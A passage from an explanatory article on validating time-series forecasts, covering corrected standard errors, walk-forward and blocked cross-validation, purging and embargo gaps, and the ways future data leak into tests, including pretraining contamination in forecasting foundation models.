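where c₀ is the variance of the squared errors, c_d is the covariance between squared errors d origins apart, and w_d is a weight. B is the bandwidth, the largest distance at which the formula counts covariances.

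In the stationary sales series, the errors of a perfect three-month forecast have the correlations given earlier, 0.64 at one month apart and 0.31 at two. If the shocks are normally distributed, the correlations between squared errors are the squares of those numbers, 0.41 and 0.10. They double the variance of the average squared error, so the 46 forecasts estimate it about as precisely as 23 independent ones would. The true mean squared error is about 51, and the standard error of an estimate from 46 forecasts is about 15, whereas the naive formula gives 10.7.

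Keeping all 46 forecasts and correcting the standard error is more efficient than forecasting only every third month, which would avoid the overlap but leave just 16 forecasts.

The errors of an optimal H-step forecast are uncorrelated beyond H − 1 steps, which suggests B = 2 for the shop. Real models are imperfect, so their errors may stay correlated for longer. The common Newey–West weights, w_d = 1 − d/(B + 1), prevent the estimated variance from becoming negative, but they also shrink the correction. With B = 2, they capture only about 60 percent of the increase in variance in this example. A larger B captures more but requires covariances that are hard to estimate from 46 errors.

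To compare two models' forecasts, the forecaster can apply the same formula to the difference between their squared errors at each origin. Dividing the average difference by its corrected standard error gives the Diebold–Mariano test. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) stresses that the test was intended for comparing forecasts and objects to its widespread use for comparing models. The two comparisons differ because a model's forecasts also depend on how accurately the forecaster could estimate its coefficients from the training data.

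Hansen and Timmermann (2015) note that the choice between fixed, sliding and expanding training windows also affects the critical values of tests of whether two models would be equally accurate if their coefficients were fully learned. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found that another test, which treats estimation error as part of the forecasting method, sometimes requires a very large bandwidth when the window slides. This is plausible because neighbouring windows share almost all their rows. An unusual month can affect the fitted coefficients for as long as it stays in the window, more than five years in the shop's case.

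In their 1972 air travel study, Armstrong and Grohman treated forecast errors as if they were independent. They applied a significance test to the 21 pairs of forecasts from two methods and rejected equal accuracy at the 1 percent level. But six of the 21 pairs were for the same year, 1968, so anything unusual about that year counted six times. The econometric model's lead over the experts was still large enough to be interesting, but the significance level is hard to trust. Armstrong later wrote in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) that statistical significance is of little value for repeated forecasts of this kind.

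### Does it reproduce real use?

The main argument for walk-forward validation is that it imitates how people will use the model. Critics of the M-Competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series by withholding the most recent data, objected that the events had already happened. Its organiser, Spyros Makridakis, then ran a second competition in real time, and Armstrong reports that the findings were similar. Withholding data therefore seems to work well enough, at least for methods that extrapolate a series without human judgment. Experts who remember the outcome are much harder to test this way.

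A more serious difference is that the models tested in the early folds are trained on much less data than the final model. The shop's first model is trained on 64 rows, while its final model will be trained on 112. This hardly matters for the seven-coefficient regression. By the 7/m rule, estimation error adds an average of 8.8 percent of the noise variance to the mean squared error over the four folds and 6.3 percent in the final model, so the walk-forward RMSE is only about 1 percent too high. The excess could be much greater for a large neural network.

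The forecaster can measure this effect by training on different amounts of data and testing on the same block. Comparing early folds with late ones doesn't isolate it, because the test period changes along with the amount of training data. If the model forecasts the fourth block much better with 100 rows than with the latest 64, more data are probably still helping, which is a reason to give the early folds less weight. If it does no better, the shorter training history made little difference.

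Walk-forward validation also tests a model on only one history. If the shop's ten years include one recession, the test can show how the model handled that recession, but using 46 origins doesn't add more recessions to the record. Drawing origins at random doesn't help, because they all come from the same record. Armstrong recommends testing on many substantially different series. This is good advice for evaluating a general method, but a shop with one sales record may have no comparable series. Even a large collection can contain less variety than its size suggests, since thousands of products sold by one retailer go through the same recessions and holidays. For a single series, it is best to report each fold's error alongside the average, so that the user can see whether one period accounts for most of the error.

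A walk-forward test can mislead if it retrains the model on a different schedule from the one used in practice. Suppose independent monthly sales jump from an average of 100 to 130 just after a fit, and the model forecasts the average of the latest 12 months available when it was last fitted. If the shop retrains every month, the forecasts gradually move to the new level, and the RMSE over the next twelve forecast origins is about 19. If the shop does not retrain that year, the RMSE is about 30. A test with monthly retraining would therefore make a model that the shop retrains once a year look much more accurate than it would be in use.

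This is easy to fix if the forecaster knows the schedule in advance, because the test can follow the same one. The test should also include any delay between the end of a month and the arrival of its sales figures, and repeat whatever else happens at each retraining. Zanotti kept the models' settings fixed when refitting them because choosing new ones each time would have taken too much computation. A company that chooses new settings at every retraining should do the same within each fold, using only the data available at that fold's first origin.

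## Blocked cross-validation and the gaps around held-out blocks

The shop's walk-forward test uses only 46 of the 112 rows for testing, and the first model trains on 64. Blocked cross-validation uses more of the record, but it trains on data from after the test period. The forecaster cuts the rows into k contiguous blocks, holds out each block in turn, fits the model to the others and averages the squared errors. With four blocks of 28 rows, the folds are as follows.

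| Fold | Held-out origins | Training origins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–33 | 34–117 |
| 2 | 34–61 | 6–33 and 62–117 |
| 3 | 62–89 | 6–61 and 90–117 |
| 4 | 90–117 | 6–89 |

Each model trains on 84 rows, and the four folds together test every row once. Random cross-validation also tests every row, but its held-out rows usually have training rows right beside them. In blocked cross-validation, only rows near the edges of a block have close neighbours in the training data. In fold 2, for example, the row with origin 48 is 14 rows away from the nearest training row. Only fold 4 trains purely on the past.

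*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) describes a trade-off between large training sets, tests that cover the whole record, and training only on the past. Walk-forward validation never tests its initial training window, while blocked cross-validation tests the whole record but trains some models on data from after their test block. The paper's framework assumes a stationary series, so it doesn't account for a sliding window's ability to adapt when the process drifts.

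### Error inside the record

Blocked cross-validation estimates the model's error in predicting a missing stretch of the record from the data on both sides. This error can be close to the error in forecasting future data if the series is stationary, but the two can differ greatly if it is not.

Suppose again that independent monthly sales average 100 for 90 months and 130 for the last 30, and that the model forecasts the average of its training data. The forecaster divides the 120 months into four blocks of 30. When any of the first three blocks is held out, the training data include all 30 months at the new level, so the model forecasts 110 and has an RMSE of about 11. When the last block is held out, the model forecasts 100 and has an RMSE of about 30. The overall RMSE is about 18, compared with about 14 from random cross-validation. The model's true RMSE for future months is about 23.

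Blocking therefore reduces the underestimate without removing it. The error of the last fold would still alert the forecaster to the change.

Holding out a block can also change how far a model has to predict. If 28 consecutive months are missing from the middle of the random walk described earlier, the rule that copies the known value nearest in time has to use a value between 1 and 14 months away, and its average error variance is 7.5 s². This average depends on the length of the gap, not the forecast horizon, so it is too high for three-month forecasts (3 s²) and too low for twelve-month forecasts (12 s²). Autoregressive rows avoid this problem because every held-out row still contains its own six latest values, and its target is always three months after the last of them.

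### From single observations to blocks

According to Schnaubelt, the idea of using continuous parts of a series as validation sets goes back to Snijders in 1988. Bergmeir and Benítez later called the k-fold version blocked cross-validation.

In 1994, Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation, which holds out one observation at a time and removes the h observations on either side of it from the training data. With 112 rows and h = 8, most of the 112 models would train on 95 rows. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, note that Burman, Chow and Nolan made h a fixed proportion of the series' length. In theory, that proportion can shrink as the series grows, but Burman, Chow and Nolan preferred to be conservative because forecasters rarely know how far the dependence extends.

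Fitting the model once per observation took a lot of computation. Racine (1997), in *Feasible Cross-Validatory Model Selection for General Stationary Processes*, reported that the standard approach needs on the order of n² calculations for a series of length n, and found a much faster formula for least-squares models.

A gap is not always necessary. Burman and Nolan (1992), in *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions*, argued that ordinary cross-validation works unaltered when the observations have a martingale-like structure, which roughly means that past errors do not help predict the next one. They worked out this case for one-step forecasts of a stationary Markov process, in which the next value depends on the past only through the latest value. Their argument is similar to the later one for shuffling autoregressive rows, and Lusompa's finite-sample bias applies here too.

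The next variant addressed the problem Lei describes, that cross-validation may keep choosing a superfluous input as the data grow. This flaw is known as inconsistency, and Shao showed in 1993 that leave-one-out cross-validation has it. When nearly all the data are in the training set, a superfluous input adds very little error, and this small penalty shrinks as fast as the noise in the comparison. *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data* (Racine, 2000) showed that h-block cross-validation is also inconsistent.

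His proposed fix, hv-block cross-validation, holds out a block of 2v + 1 observations, removes h more on each side, and moves the block forward one observation at a time. With v = 2 and h = 8, the shop would fit 108 models, most of them to 91 rows.

Racine's argument that hv-block cross-validation is consistent relied on it being a balanced incomplete block design, in which every pair of observations appears together in equally many held-out sets. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) points out that it is not. With five-row blocks, for instance, neighbouring rows in the middle of the record appear together in four held-out blocks, while rows ten apart never appear together. Whether hv-block is consistent is therefore an open question, though it could still choose models well in practice.

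Bergmeir and Benítez used a form that needs less computation, with k separate blocks and h rows removed on either side of each one. Schnaubelt's paper describes this correctly in words, but its printed formula trims the held-out block instead of the training data. The result can also depend on where the block boundaries fall. *Beyond average warming* (2026), a study of temperature patterns within the day, reduces this dependence by repeating the procedure several times, shifting all the boundaries each time.

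In modified cross-validation, the forecaster shuffles the rows into folds, then removes every training row that is too close in time to a held-out one. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that this can leave too little training data. In the shop's case, ten folds and a gap of eight rows would leave, on average, fewer than 20 of about 100 training rows. Eleven scattered rows have far more neighbours than eleven consecutive ones, so holding out blocks means removing many fewer training rows.

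### The gap in the 120-month example

How large should the gap be for the shop's three-month forecasts? The strictest rule is that no training row may share a value with any held-out row. The last held-out row in fold 2 has origin 61, so it uses months 56 to 61 as inputs and month 64 as its target. The first later row with no value in common has origin 70, since its inputs start at month 65. The forecaster therefore has to remove the eight rows with origins 62 to 69, and by the same reasoning the eight rows with origins 26 to 33. In general, the gap on each side is

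p + H − 1 = 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 rows.

Holding out a middle block then leaves 68 training rows instead of 84. A block at either end of the record needs a gap on only one side, so holding it out leaves 76.

But this rule also removes harmless overlaps. The row with origin 31 has month 34 as its target, and month 34 is an input to the first held-out row, which has origin 34. A forecaster working in month 34 would know that month's sales and could legitimately train on them. The same goes for any inputs the two rows share.

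The rows with origins 32 and 33 are different because their targets, months 35 and 36, would still be in the future. Removing them leaves the same gap of H − 1 rows that a walk-forward test needs. Removing two rows on each side of the block also means that a perfect model's errors in the training and held-out rows share no monthly shocks.

On the later side of the block, the rows with origins 62 to 69 also each have at least one held-out target among their inputs, which could never happen in a real forecast. This is less serious than training on the target itself, and for a one-month model with all the right lags, the resulting bias disappears as the series grows. A flexible model fitted to a short series could be affected more, so it seems sensible to remove these rows too.

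| Rows removed before | Rows removed after | Training rows left | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | Shocks common to training and held-out errors |
| 2 | 8 | 74 | The same, plus held-out targets used as training inputs |
| 8 | 8 | 68 | Every shared value |

For the shop, the 74-row version is a reasonable default because the six extra rows that the symmetrical gap removes contain only information a forecaster would have known. The choice hardly matters for the seven-coefficient regression, since training on 68 rows instead of 84 raises the RMSE by only about 1 percent.

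p should cover all the past data the inputs use. If the shop adds average sales over the past twelve months as an input, each row uses data from twelve months back, and the strict gap grows from 8 rows to 14.

Rows that share no values can still be correlated. After a gap of eight rows, the first training row begins with month 65, the month after the last held-out target. In the stationary sales series, sales in adjacent months have a correlation of 0.8. Schnaubelt suggests choosing h so that observations at least h apart are independent. In this series the correlation never reaches zero, but it falls below 0.05 at 14 months. Keeping all the values in the two sets at least that far apart would require a gap of 21 rows on each side and leave only 42 training rows.

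Such a large gap is unnecessary if the model has all the lags it needs, because the correlation then affects the target only through inputs that the forecaster knows. The gap may be worthwhile if the residuals show that the model is missing lags, though adding them is better. Rabinowicz and Rosset also note that separating the folds often means leaving out training data, which their correction to the score avoids.

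### Purging and embargo

In finance, a row's target often covers a period, such as the return over the next 20 days, so targets that start on different days can overlap. Marcos López de Prado, a quantitative investor, developed purged cross-validation for this situation in 2017. Purging removes the training rows whose target periods overlap with those of the held-out rows. An embargo removes a further stretch of rows after the held-out block, because their inputs may still reflect what happened during it. If the shop were predicting its total sales over the next three months, it would purge two rows on each side of a middle block. An embargo of six more rows would then produce the 74-row training set in the table.

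*KellyBoost* (2026), which chooses investment portfolios with decision trees, compares settings on data from 2003 to 2012 by holding out every eleventh row. It purges the h − 1 rows before each held-out row, where h is the length of the target period, and embargoes the 60 rows after it. *KellyBoost* calls this a purged walk-forward, although the model also trains on data from after the held-out row. For that reason, it uses the scores only to rank settings and never quotes them as performance. It measures performance in a separate test on data from 2013 to 2026 that trains only on the past, which seems a sensible way to split the two tasks.

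An embargo, the gap left after a test block, is unnecessary when each model trains only on data from before that block. For this reason, *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), which forecasts stock market risk with expanding and sliding windows, leaves a gap before each test block but none after it.

Terms vary between papers. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) uses "embargo" for all the rows it excludes next to a test period. It requires an embargo at least as long as the horizon and fixes its length before the evaluation. Fixing the length in advance is wise because tuning it on the evaluation score would make that score too optimistic.

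Gaps can take up a lot of data when each row draws on a long history. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) requires the purge to be longer than the span of information that a single training label can involve. For its market data, this meant purging 140 trading days before each validation block and another 140 before each test block, although the blocks lasted only 126 days.

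López de Prado also proposed combinatorial purged cross-validation, which holds out several blocks at once in every possible combination. Holding out the shop's four blocks two at a time gives six combinations, and each block appears in three of them. The forecaster can therefore assemble three complete sets of forecasts for the decade, known as backtest paths, and see how much the score varies between them. However, each model trains on at most 56 rows before the gaps are removed, and the forecaster must fit six models instead of four. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* lists the same drawbacks and gives better sampling of regimes and paths as the main benefit, although the shop's three paths all cover the same ten years.

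There is some evidence for the combinatorial version. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison of validation methods in finance that found it reduced the risk of overfitting more than the alternatives did, though walk-forward validation is still the industry standard for realistic trading simulations. Overfitting here means choosing a trading strategy that did well in the past by luck, so the finding is about selecting a strategy rather than assessing its performance.

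### When blocks and gaps are too large

Cooper and colleagues studied how block and gap sizes affect model selection. They simulated stationary series of 100 values, in which each value depended on the previous two and on some outside inputs. They used several forms of cross-validation to choose between two simplified models, one of which left out a useful input. Holding some of the parameters fixed allowed them to calculate each scheme's probability of choosing the worse model.

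When the values were dependent, the probability of choosing the worse model fell at first as the block or the gap grew, then rose as the training set became too small. Making the block long enough to capture the dependence between values mattered most. Schemes that trained only on the past chose the worse model substantially more often than schemes that also used later data, because they had less to train on. Cooper and colleagues think the best design is unlikely to exclude all later observations. They limit this conclusion to choosing between models and do not claim that schemes using later data give nearly unbiased estimates of the error. Their series were also stationary, so later data were as relevant as earlier data.

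How they scored a block mattered even more than its size. Their models assign probabilities to outcomes, so a forecaster can score a held-out block as a whole or one value at a time. If errors in neighbouring months are strongly and positively correlated, two errors of +10 are much more likely than +10 followed by −10, but scoring each month separately treats the two cases alike. With the strongest dependence they tried, scoring values separately led them to choose the worse model almost every time, while scoring whole blocks worked about as well as it did for independent data.

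This result depends partly on what "worse" means. Cooper and colleagues judged the models by their predictions of whole sequences. When they judged them by individual values instead, even a perfect measurement would usually have favoured the simpler model when dependence was strong. Scoring whole blocks may therefore not help a shop that cares only about its RMSE, which treats each month separately.

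### Fuel consumption on an icebreaker

In a practical comparison, Chittamuru and colleagues use models to estimate an icebreaker's fuel use in litres per hour from its speed, its draft (how deep it sits in the water), the wind and the waves. Past fuel use is not an input, because the aim is to estimate consumption before a voyage. Neighbouring records, one second apart, are almost identical.

The study uses "sequential k-fold" for blocked cross-validation as defined here, with five blocks. It uses "blocked" for a different scheme, which cuts the record into three blocks and, within each block, trains a separate model on the first 90 percent and tests it on the last 10 percent. Other papers may use "blocked" in either sense, so it helps to check which rows each model trains on.

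The table shows each split's RMSE estimate, followed by the RMSE on the final 20 percent of the record. The models are ridge regression (a linear model that shrinks its coefficients), a random forest and XGBoost (a boosting method). All use speed over ground, the only speed measure available before departure. The models used default settings under the random split and settings selected separately under each of the other three schemes.

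| Split | Ridge: estimated, later | Random forest: estimated, later | XGBoost: estimated, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80:20 | 77, 65 | 17, 188 | 23, 169 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 98, 65 | 111, 114 | 104, 161 |
| Expanding window | 110, 65 | 114, 128 | 110, 90 |
| Training and testing inside separate blocks | 157, 65 | 83, 114 | 73, 132 |

With a random split, the forest appeared to be more than four times as accurate as ridge regression. On the later data, its error was almost three times as large, and a constant forecast of the average would have done better. Repeating the random split ten times hardly changed the scores, so their stability was not evidence that they were accurate.

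Blocked cross-validation correctly ranked ridge regression first of the three models, and its error estimate for the forest was close. But it overestimated the error of ridge regression by 33 litres per hour and underestimated that of XGBoost by 57. Training and testing inside separate blocks wrongly ranked ridge regression last. A physics formula with three coefficients, based on draft and the cube of speed, had an RMSE of 86 on the later data, lower than every tuned tree-based model in the table.

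The choice of scheme made the largest difference to XGBoost. Its RMSE on later data was 161 with the settings chosen by blocked cross-validation and 90 with those chosen by the expanding window. These two figures should be treated with some caution because the study's significance tests imply about 119 and 94 instead, although the reported and implied figures agree for the forest. Blocked cross-validation is still worse by the implied figures. But when the models also had the ship's speed through the water as an input, the same tests show that the expanding window chose the worst XGBoost settings of the three schemes.

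All these comparisons rest on one later period from one ship. The ship's draft varied in the training data but stayed at 5.995 metres in the later period, so the tree-based models' results depended heavily on how much they had relied on draft. Tree-based models also cannot predict values outside the range they were trained on. Chittamuru and colleagues suggest that data from more ships and seasons might narrow or reverse the linear models' lead.

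They also acknowledge that records on either side of a block boundary may describe almost the same state of the ship. This affects only a small part of each block. Leaving out an hour of records on each side would remove at most 7,200 of roughly 2.5 million training rows, whereas the shop's strict gap removes 16 of its 84.

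## How information from the future leaks into a test

Leaving out rows around a held-out block keeps some future information from the model, but more can leak in several other ways, most of which also affect walk-forward tests. A forecaster can find these leaks by checking, for each number that influences a forecast, whether anyone could have known it at the forecast origin.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems that use language models, formally defines a forecast as admissible only if it depends on nothing outside Iₜ, all the information available before the decision time t. The survey distinguishes feature leakage, where the model's inputs contain future information, from parametric leakage, where the model's parameters contain future information from training.

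At the end of month 72, the shop knows its sales to date and the dates of next year's public holidays, but not its average sales over the whole ten years or which of 20 models will do best over the next four years. Advertising spending in month 75 is a fair input if the shop fixes its budget three months ahead, but not if the manager decides week by week. Baygin and colleagues therefore define leakage by the prediction time, the target population and the intended use.

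Blocked cross-validation fails this test on purpose, because most of its folds train on later months, which can be acceptable for a stationary series.

Leakage is easy to confuse with overfitting and regime change because all three can leave a model less accurate in use than its score suggested. A sound test reveals overfitting through high error on the test block. Leakage makes the test itself faulty, so a poor model can score well. With a regime change, the test may be sound, but nobody could have known at the forecast origin that its score would stop applying.

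Leakage is common. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in hundreds of papers across 17 fields. The usual defence is to split the data chronologically, but this fully prevents few of the ways that future information can leak into a test.

| Route | Does a chronological split stop it? | Remedy |
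|---|---|---|
| Scaling or smoothing the whole record | No | Prepare the data separately for each fold, using only past values |
| Figures published or revised later | No | Use the data as they stood at each origin |
| Settings chosen on the test block | No | Choose them on a validation block |
| Windows cut before the split | Yes, except for H − 1 rows | Leave those rows out |
| Related series that share a shock | Only if all series have the same cutoff date | Use one cutoff date for every series |
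| Pretraining data that cover the test period | No | Test on data from after the model's training |

### Scaling and smoothing

Neural networks usually train better on values of moderate size, so forecasters often normalise a series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *REFORMS* cites normalising the training and test data together as an example of leakage.

Suppose again that independent monthly sales average 100 for 90 months and 130 for the last 30, and the forecaster tests on those last 30. The training mean is 100, but the mean of the whole record is 107.5. In the extreme case, a model is regularised so strongly that it always forecasts zero in scaled units, which is whatever mean the forecaster subtracted. Its RMSE is about 30 with the training mean and about 23 with the mean of the whole record, and the entire improvement comes from including the test months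 in the mean. An ordinary linear regression would be unaffected, because its coefficients adjust to cancel any change of scale.

Smoothing can do much more damage. A centred three-month average for month 72 is the mean of sales in months 71, 72 and 73. If the shop adds it as an input to a one-month forecast, a linear regression can recover month 73 exactly by multiplying the average by three and subtracting sales in months 71 and 72. The test error is then zero on any series, even a random walk. For the shop's three-month forecasts, a centred seven-month average would reduce the RMSE on a random walk by about 62 percent. Seasonal adjustment, trend extraction and filling in missing months cause the same problem whenever they use values from later months.

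Hewamalage and colleagues warn that walk-forward tests are naturally open to leakage, because data from one test period become training data for the next. A forecaster can cause leakage by preparing the whole record once and reusing it in every fold. To check for this, the forecaster can cut the record off at month 72, prepare the data again from scratch, and compare the inputs for month 72 with those from the full record. Any inputs that differ depend on later data.

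### Figures published or revised later

That check cannot detect a figure that is in today's copy of the data but was not in the copy available at the time. Suppose the shop uses a regional retail index that is published six weeks after each month ends. At the end of month 72, the newest figure is for month 70, so a row with origin 72 leaks future information if it includes the index for month 71.

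Revisions are harder to notice. If statisticians first put the index for month 70 at 102 and later corrected it to 99, a table downloaded today contains only 99. The forecaster needs the old versions, which many data providers do not keep. *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform that scores forecasts of electricity data as the outcomes arrive, archives each version so that researchers can reconstruct the data a model had at any past forecast origin. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts of activity on the software site GitHub and always leaves out the latest forecast origin because the observations after it may be incomplete.

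A benchmark built from a single copy of the data cannot fully avoid leakage from later revisions. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks for comparing models. Some of them use an August 2025 copy of FRED-MD, a database of US economic indicators, and test on 20 successive periods. Forecasts for the earlier periods may therefore use figures that statisticians revised after the forecast origin.

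Weather data can leak future information in a similar way. If a test gives the model the recorded temperature for the target month, its error will be too low, since in real use the shop would have only a weather forecast.

### Settings chosen on the test block

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) calls repeated evaluation on the same data multi-test leakage, because the developer is then very likely to base decisions on the results. Suppose the forecaster tries 20 equally good models with a true RMSE of 8, and their scores on the test block vary by luck with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the luck is independent, the lowest of the 20 scores averages about 7.1. Much of the luck is shared when models are tested on the same months, which makes the bias smaller but does not remove it. Using the test block to decide when to stop training is the same kind of mistake.

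Choosing the test data after seeing the results has a similar effect. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Roque and colleagues in which a researcher could make 46 percent of the models look like the best available by cherry-picking just four test datasets.

### Windows cut before the split

The shop's forecaster can cut the sales record into rows before or after splitting it into training and test sets. If the forecaster cuts first and splits chronologically, only the last H − 1 training rows contain leakage, and the usual walk-forward gap removes them.

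Splitting the series before cutting it into rows is safe but wastes test data. If the shop sets aside months 109 to 120 and cuts rows only from within them, it gets four test rows. Testing from origins 108 to 117 gives ten, and the six extra rows use only inputs that the forecaster would have known at the time.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this order matters. Their data were 1,462 daily mean temperatures, about four years' worth, and their model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step. In the "leaky" version, they cut windows from the whole series and then split them. In the "clean" version, they split the series first. They compared three validation schemes:

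- a two-way chronological split, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing;
- a three-way chronological split, with 70 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing;
- ten-fold cross-validation without shuffling.

They began with six leaky baseline set-ups that differed in training length, use of early stopping and whether the split was random or sequential. They chose one for closer study, which used a sequential split and up to 100 passes through the training data, stopping early after ten without improvement. They then varied the number of past days in each window and the "lag step", which they treat as the forecast horizon, and repeated each experiment, usually ten times. The table shows the mean RMSE for the clean version, then the leaky one.

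| Window (days) | Lag step | Two-way split | Three-way split | Ten-fold | Ten-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.65, 1.65 | 1.73, 1.65 | 1.73, 1.65 | 4.8% |
| 7 | 1 | 1.69, 1.65 | 1.72, 1.67 | 1.76, 1.63 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.66, 1.66 | 1.68, 1.65 | 1.94, 1.86 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.75, 1.80 | 1.88, 1.85 | 2.09, 1.68 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.03, 1.98 | 2.61, 2.48 | 2.89, 2.30 | 20.5% |

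Cutting windows before splitting the data had the largest effects in ten-fold cross-validation, where it reduced the RMSE from 2.0868 to 1.6841 at lag step 2 and from 2.8925 to 2.2987 at lag step 3. In the two- and three-way splits, the effect ranged from a 2.5 percent increase in RMSE to a 5.0 percent reduction. Albelali and Ahmed conclude that ten-fold cross-validation is the most vulnerable to leakage, and that forecasters should split the data before cutting windows.

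The small effects under chronological splits are expected because the two versions differ only near one or two boundaries. Overlapping windows are a less convincing explanation for the 20 percent reductions. Ten-fold cross-validation without shuffling is blocked cross-validation, so in both versions nine of the ten folds train on temperatures recorded after the test block. Albelali and Ahmed describe the clean version as strictly chronological, but it removes only the overlap at the edges of each block.

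That overlap is small. With a ten-day window and a three-day horizon, each fold of the leaky version holds out 145 rows. Of these, 12 have targets that also appear as inputs in later training rows. At the origins of two more, the targets of the last training rows before the block are still in the future. If errors are spread evenly over the block, even predicting all 14 rows perfectly would lower the RMSE by only about 5 percent, so something else must account for most of the reduction.

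The clean version also has fewer usable windows. A block of 146 days yields 134 test rows instead of 145, because the first days of each block serve only as inputs, so the two versions test on slightly different days. If the software joined the two parts of the training data before cutting windows, a few training rows in each fold would also combine days from both sides of the missing block. These differences seem too small to explain a 20 percent change, but they mean that leakage isn't the only difference between the two versions.

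In the leaky ten-fold runs with a ten-day window, the RMSE was lower at lag step 2 than at lag step 1, although predicting further ahead should be harder. At lag step 2, the clean RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.47 between runs, against 0.01 for the leaky RMSE, so a few failed training runs may have raised the average clean RMSE. Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation at lag step 3, where the clean runs had a standard deviation of only 0.07.

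A better experiment would vary only the leakage. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) does this for five kinds of leakage in classification. It pairs each leaky run with a leak-free run that uses the same data split, type of model and error measure. Albelali and Ahmed also studied only one dataset and one kind of model, so their percentages should not be used as a general correction for leakage.

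Their baseline runs suggest that shuffling may matter more than whether the data is cut before or after splitting. With 50 passes and no early stopping, the RMSE was 1.63 for a random two-way split and 1.78 for a sequential one. But the two splits test on different days, so the weather may explain some of the difference.

### Related series that share a shock

A model trained on many series can pick up information about one series from another. Suppose the shop has two branches, and each month's sales differ from 100 by a shock common to both, with a standard deviation of 4, and a separate shock to each branch, with a standard deviation of 3. Without leakage, the best forecast for either branch is 100, with an RMSE of 5. If the forecaster holds out the last year of one branch but trains on the other branch's full record, a model with the date as an input can use the second branch's sales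 to predict the first's, with an RMSE of about 3.8 at best. Ending both training records on the same date prevents this.

Meyer and colleagues describe a real example by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who used metro, bus, road and train traffic in Madrid during 2024. The metro series was never in the training data. The mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign) was 439 when the training data from the other series stopped at the start of the metro test period, and 248, about 43 percent lower, when it continued through that period.

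Almost all of the training series in Madrid were closely related to the metro. To test whether the effect persists when few series are related, Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer, a type of neural network, on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices. The stock data ended in December 2019 in one version and December 2020 in the other. Both versions then forecast the 2020 values of the American S&P 500 index, which was in neither training set. Until 1 May, a period that includes the pandemic crash, the mean absolute error averaged 190 for the version trained on 2020 stock data and 217 for the other. The version with the 2020 data did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May, both averaged about 108.

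This experiment covers one index and one crisis. Meyer and colleagues also tuned the two versions separately, using stock data from the second half of 2020 to choose settings for the overlapping version, so part of the difference may come from the settings. However, choosing settings on data from the test year is also a form of leakage.

Researchers disagree about whether hourly and daily versions of the same series count as overlapping. Shchur and colleagues don't count resampled versions as leakage in *fev-bench*, while Meyer and colleagues argue that these versions should count. Meyer and colleagues are right by the test of what anyone could have known at the forecast origin, because a model trained on hourly sales through December has information about every daily total in December.

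### Test data inside pretrained models

The risk of overlap is greatest for pretrained forecasting models, or time series foundation models, such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai. Developers train such a model on a huge collection of series, and users apply it to new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting). Splitting the user's record chronologically does not prevent leakage if the developers trained the model on data from the test period.

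Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where the test series itself is in the training data, from indirect leakage, where the training data include related series from the same period. They traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets, only 6 percent of which had never been used to train any of the models. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as unseen data to test Chronos and TimesFM.

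A 2024 benchmark inadvertently included three test datasets that some of the models had already been trained on. Meyer and colleagues report that these models had a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than the best models without the overlap. An error cannot fall by more than 100 percent, and they give no formula. The figures make sense only if they divide the difference by the overlapping model's own error. The other models' errors would then be 1.47 to 2.84 times as large, so the overlapping models' errors would be about 32 to 65 percent lower. On datasets without overlap, the best pretrained model's reported advantage was only 0.3 to 14 percent.

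That contrast suggests a large effect, but the models may also have differed in skill on those datasets. Aksu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the model's design the same. They retrained Moirai without the test data and compared it with the original, whose training data included 0.1 percent of the test data. According to a summary by Meyer and colleagues, the original's mean percentage error was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones.

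These averages call for some caution. Two thirds of the figures for one of the four datasets in the summary are identical to those of another dataset at a different horizon, which looks like a copying error. Without that dataset, the advantages shrink to about 7, 11 and 23 points. The original model was also less accurate than the retrained one in several comparisons. The two versions had different training data overall, so the overlap may not be the only cause.

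Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, the most careful measurement so far. Using daily rainfall records from 2010 to 2014, they compared Chronos's forecasts for gauges whose records matched its training files value by value with its forecasts for nearby gauges that were not in those files. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on, because their rainfall was harder to predict. After adjusting for this difficulty, they put an upper limit of 5.2 percent on the advantage from overlap, measured in the loss that Chronos minimises in training. The limit rose to 5.7 percent when they allowed for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms.

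They also added copies of series to the training data of six models and continued the training. The copies made a detectable difference in five of the models after 8 to 80 repetitions, but made none in Moirai even after 320. They estimate that Chronos's original training used each day of the rainfall records only about once, which would explain the small effect.

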